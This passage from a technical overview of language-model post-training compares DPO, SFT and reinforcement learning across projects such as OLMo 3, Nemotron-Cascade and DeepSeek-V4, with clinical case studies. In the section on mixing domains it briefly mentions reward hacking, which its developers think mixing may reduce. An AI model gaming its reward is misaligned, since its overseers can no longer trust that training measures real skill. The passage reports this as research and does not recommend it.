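An early 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.3 before preference training. DPO raised that average to 72.9, whereas SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered it from 70.3 to 64.5.

DPO can also prepare the policy for reinforcement learning by shortening its answers. For OLMo 3 Instruct, the developers kept chosen and rejected answers in the conversation data within 100 tokens of each other in length. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO but gave a better model after reinforcement learning. They suspect that shorter answers let the 7-billion-parameter model make better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer during training.

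Another reason to run DPO first is that reinforcement learning rollouts are slow. Those of the Think models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In a typical run, each step of reinforcement learning took about 1,000 seconds. The weight updates took only 125 of those seconds, and the learner was idle for the rest while answers were generated. Anything the model can learn from DPO beforehand therefore means fewer rollouts.

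### Training several skills without losing others

OLMo 3 mixes its domains in a single reinforcement learning run. When the developers trained an SFT model on precise instructions alone, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on the full mix raised the IFEval score about as much without lowering the AlpacaEval score. The mixed run had lower training rewards in each domain than single-domain runs, but it did no worse on the benchmarks. The developers think mixing may reduce reward hacking.

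Nvidia's developers instead train on one domain at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade* starts with a learned reward model for general requests, then moves to precise instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. They separate the domains partly because checking a mathematics answer is orders of magnitude faster than running code, and a mixed batch would have to wait for its slowest tests. Separate training also lets them choose settings and answer lengths to suit each domain.

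Across the sequence, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 17.9 points on Arena-Hard, 19.4 on IFEval, 7.3 on AIME 2025 and 14.4 on LiveCodeBench, but only 0.7 on MMLU. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that later stages rarely reversed earlier gains, and that the first stage improved reasoning partly by making answers less wordy, which fits the experience with OLMo 3 Instruct. Because the two projects used different models and data, their results don't show whether mixing or separating the domains works better.

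Some developers train a separate specialist model for each domain and then combine the specialists. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model that its developers first train with SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mainly on science and mathematics. They then train 12 specialists, including one for coding and one for office work, each with SFT and reinforcement learning in its own domain.

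Some recipes combine specialist models through on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a specialist gives to each token. Because the specialist provides a target for every token, this step needs neither a reward model nor a value model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes a similar approach and trains the specialists with GRPO.

### What developers reported in 2026

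Recipes from 2026 use GRPO-like methods, value models and preference pairs. Mellum 2's developers use a version of GRPO to train both a direct-answer model and a reasoning model. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), they don't need a reward model, whose errors could dominate training, because a program can check the answer to every training prompt. GLM-5.2 was trained with SAO, which relies on a value model and suits long tasks with tools. The LLM-jp-4 project still collects preference pairs to make its models more helpful.

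Other reports give less detail about the algorithm or the data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) outlines SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, but its pipeline overview doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm. The *Solar Open 2* report leaves out the composition of the data for its first two stages. Makers of closed models have often disclosed even less. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. A few open reports therefore can't show how common each method is.

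DeepSeek's developers credit essentially all of the gains in V4.1-Flash to better training tasks and environments. They generated tasks with reference solutions, built simulated settings for agents, and filtered the results by quality and difficulty. They conclude that this work currently produces much larger gains than new algorithms. Their experience shows that a standard algorithm can keep producing gains when the data improve. But they deliberately did not change the algorithm, so their results provide little evidence about what a better one would have added.

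### Which clinical tasks gain from preference training?

Specialist fields often have only a few thousand examples, so a developer needs to know whether DPO is worth adding to SFT. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They trained each model with SFT, picked the best version on a development set, and then ran DPO on it with the same prompts and preferred answers.

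For diagnosis and treatment, the prompts were multiple-choice questions from medical board exams rewritten as open questions, and the rejected answer was a random wrong option. For summaries of hospital discharge notes, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and Llama 2 7B wrote the rejected ones. For classification and triage, the rejected answer was the wrong label. The table gives scores for the original model, the model after SFT and the model after DPO. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct.

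| Task | Measure | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a urinary tract infection | F1 | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Choose a diagnosis or treatment | Accuracy | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summarize a discharge note | Rating out of 5 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Decide who should answer a patient's message | F1 | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
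| Decide whether a message is urgent | F1 | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |

SFT was enough for recognizing an infection, which only required applying an explicit rule about symptoms and test results. DPO clearly improved on SFT in diagnosis and in deciding who should answer a message. It also helped Llama judge urgency, but it didn't help Mistral do so.

The summary ratings are weaker evidence, because GPT-4 judged the summaries and had also written the preferred ones. DPO may partly have taught the models to write in a style that GPT-4 rates highly. The diagnosis results are more convincing, since at least two physicians graded every answer and agreed 97.2% of the time.

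Savage and colleagues suggest that rejected answers help a model recognize more complex patterns, while SFT mainly strengthens associations between words. This doesn't easily explain the triage results. A message is either urgent or not, so the correct label already determines the wrong one, and the rejected answer adds no information. The gain must come from the way the DPO loss uses the labels, or from the extra round of training and tuning. A second round of SFT with the same amount of tuning would help separate these explanations.

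DPO took about two to four times as much computing time as SFT. For 1,000 steps on the summaries, SFT took about 50 minutes on one processor and DPO took about 160. Savage and colleagues compared only these two methods, so their results don't show whether PPO or GRPO would have done better. The exam questions had known answers, so online training would have been possible with a suitable checker.

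Preference pairs can also target a single fault. *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a review, describes work by Banerjee and colleagues on a model that writes reports from medical images. The model tended to mention earlier examinations that it had invented, a fault specific enough for a pair to show directly. DPO on pairs selected with GPT-4 taught the model to avoid this without making the reports less clinically accurate.

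One recipe may also not suit every language. About 8% of the preference prompts for Tülu 3 and 2.5% of those for OLMo 3 Instruct come from Aya, a multilingual collection. But neither project's main benchmarks test whether the gains carry over to languages other than English. Translation is also hard to classify as checkable or open-ended. A reference translation may exist, but a good translation can use quite different words, so an exact match would be a poor reward.

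### Matching the method to the task

The table combines these results with the experiments on algorithms, reward models and value models. Some entries are based on only one study each, and few studies compared every method on the same task.

| Task | Checkable answer | Length and cost of a rollout | Available judge | Method the evidence favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Short to long | Program | Online training with GRPO, PPO or online DPO | Several studies |
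| Competitive programming | Yes | Medium to long | Tests, if they are thorough | Online reinforcement learning | Several studies |
| Long reasoning from a strong SFT model | Yes | Long and costly | Program | Offline DPO first, then reinforcement learning | **One study**, OLMo 3 |
| Precise instructions | Yes | Short | Program, plus a judge for overall quality | Verifiable rewards, mixed with conversation prompts | Several studies for the rewards, **one** for mixing |
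| Tasks with dozens of tool calls | Often, at the end | Very long and costly | Tests | PPO with a pretrained value model for small batches, either PPO or GRPO for large ones | Several studies for value models, **one** for the effect of batch size |
| Open conversation with a good judge | No | Short | Reward model suited to the policy and prompts | Online DPO, GRPO or PPO, with separate checks on quality | Several studies |
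| Open conversation on a small budget | No | Too costly to sample during training | Stored preferences | Offline DPO | Several studies |
| Classification by an explicit rule | Yes | A few tokens | Expert labels | SFT alone | **One study**, on urinary tract infections |
| Diagnosis and assigning patient messages | Yes, sometimes with expert grading | Short | Expert labels or exam answers | SFT, then offline DPO | **One study**, without online methods |
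| Removing one known fault | Sometimes | Medium | Model that can recognize the fault | Offline DPO on pairs that show the fault | **One study**, on radiology reports |
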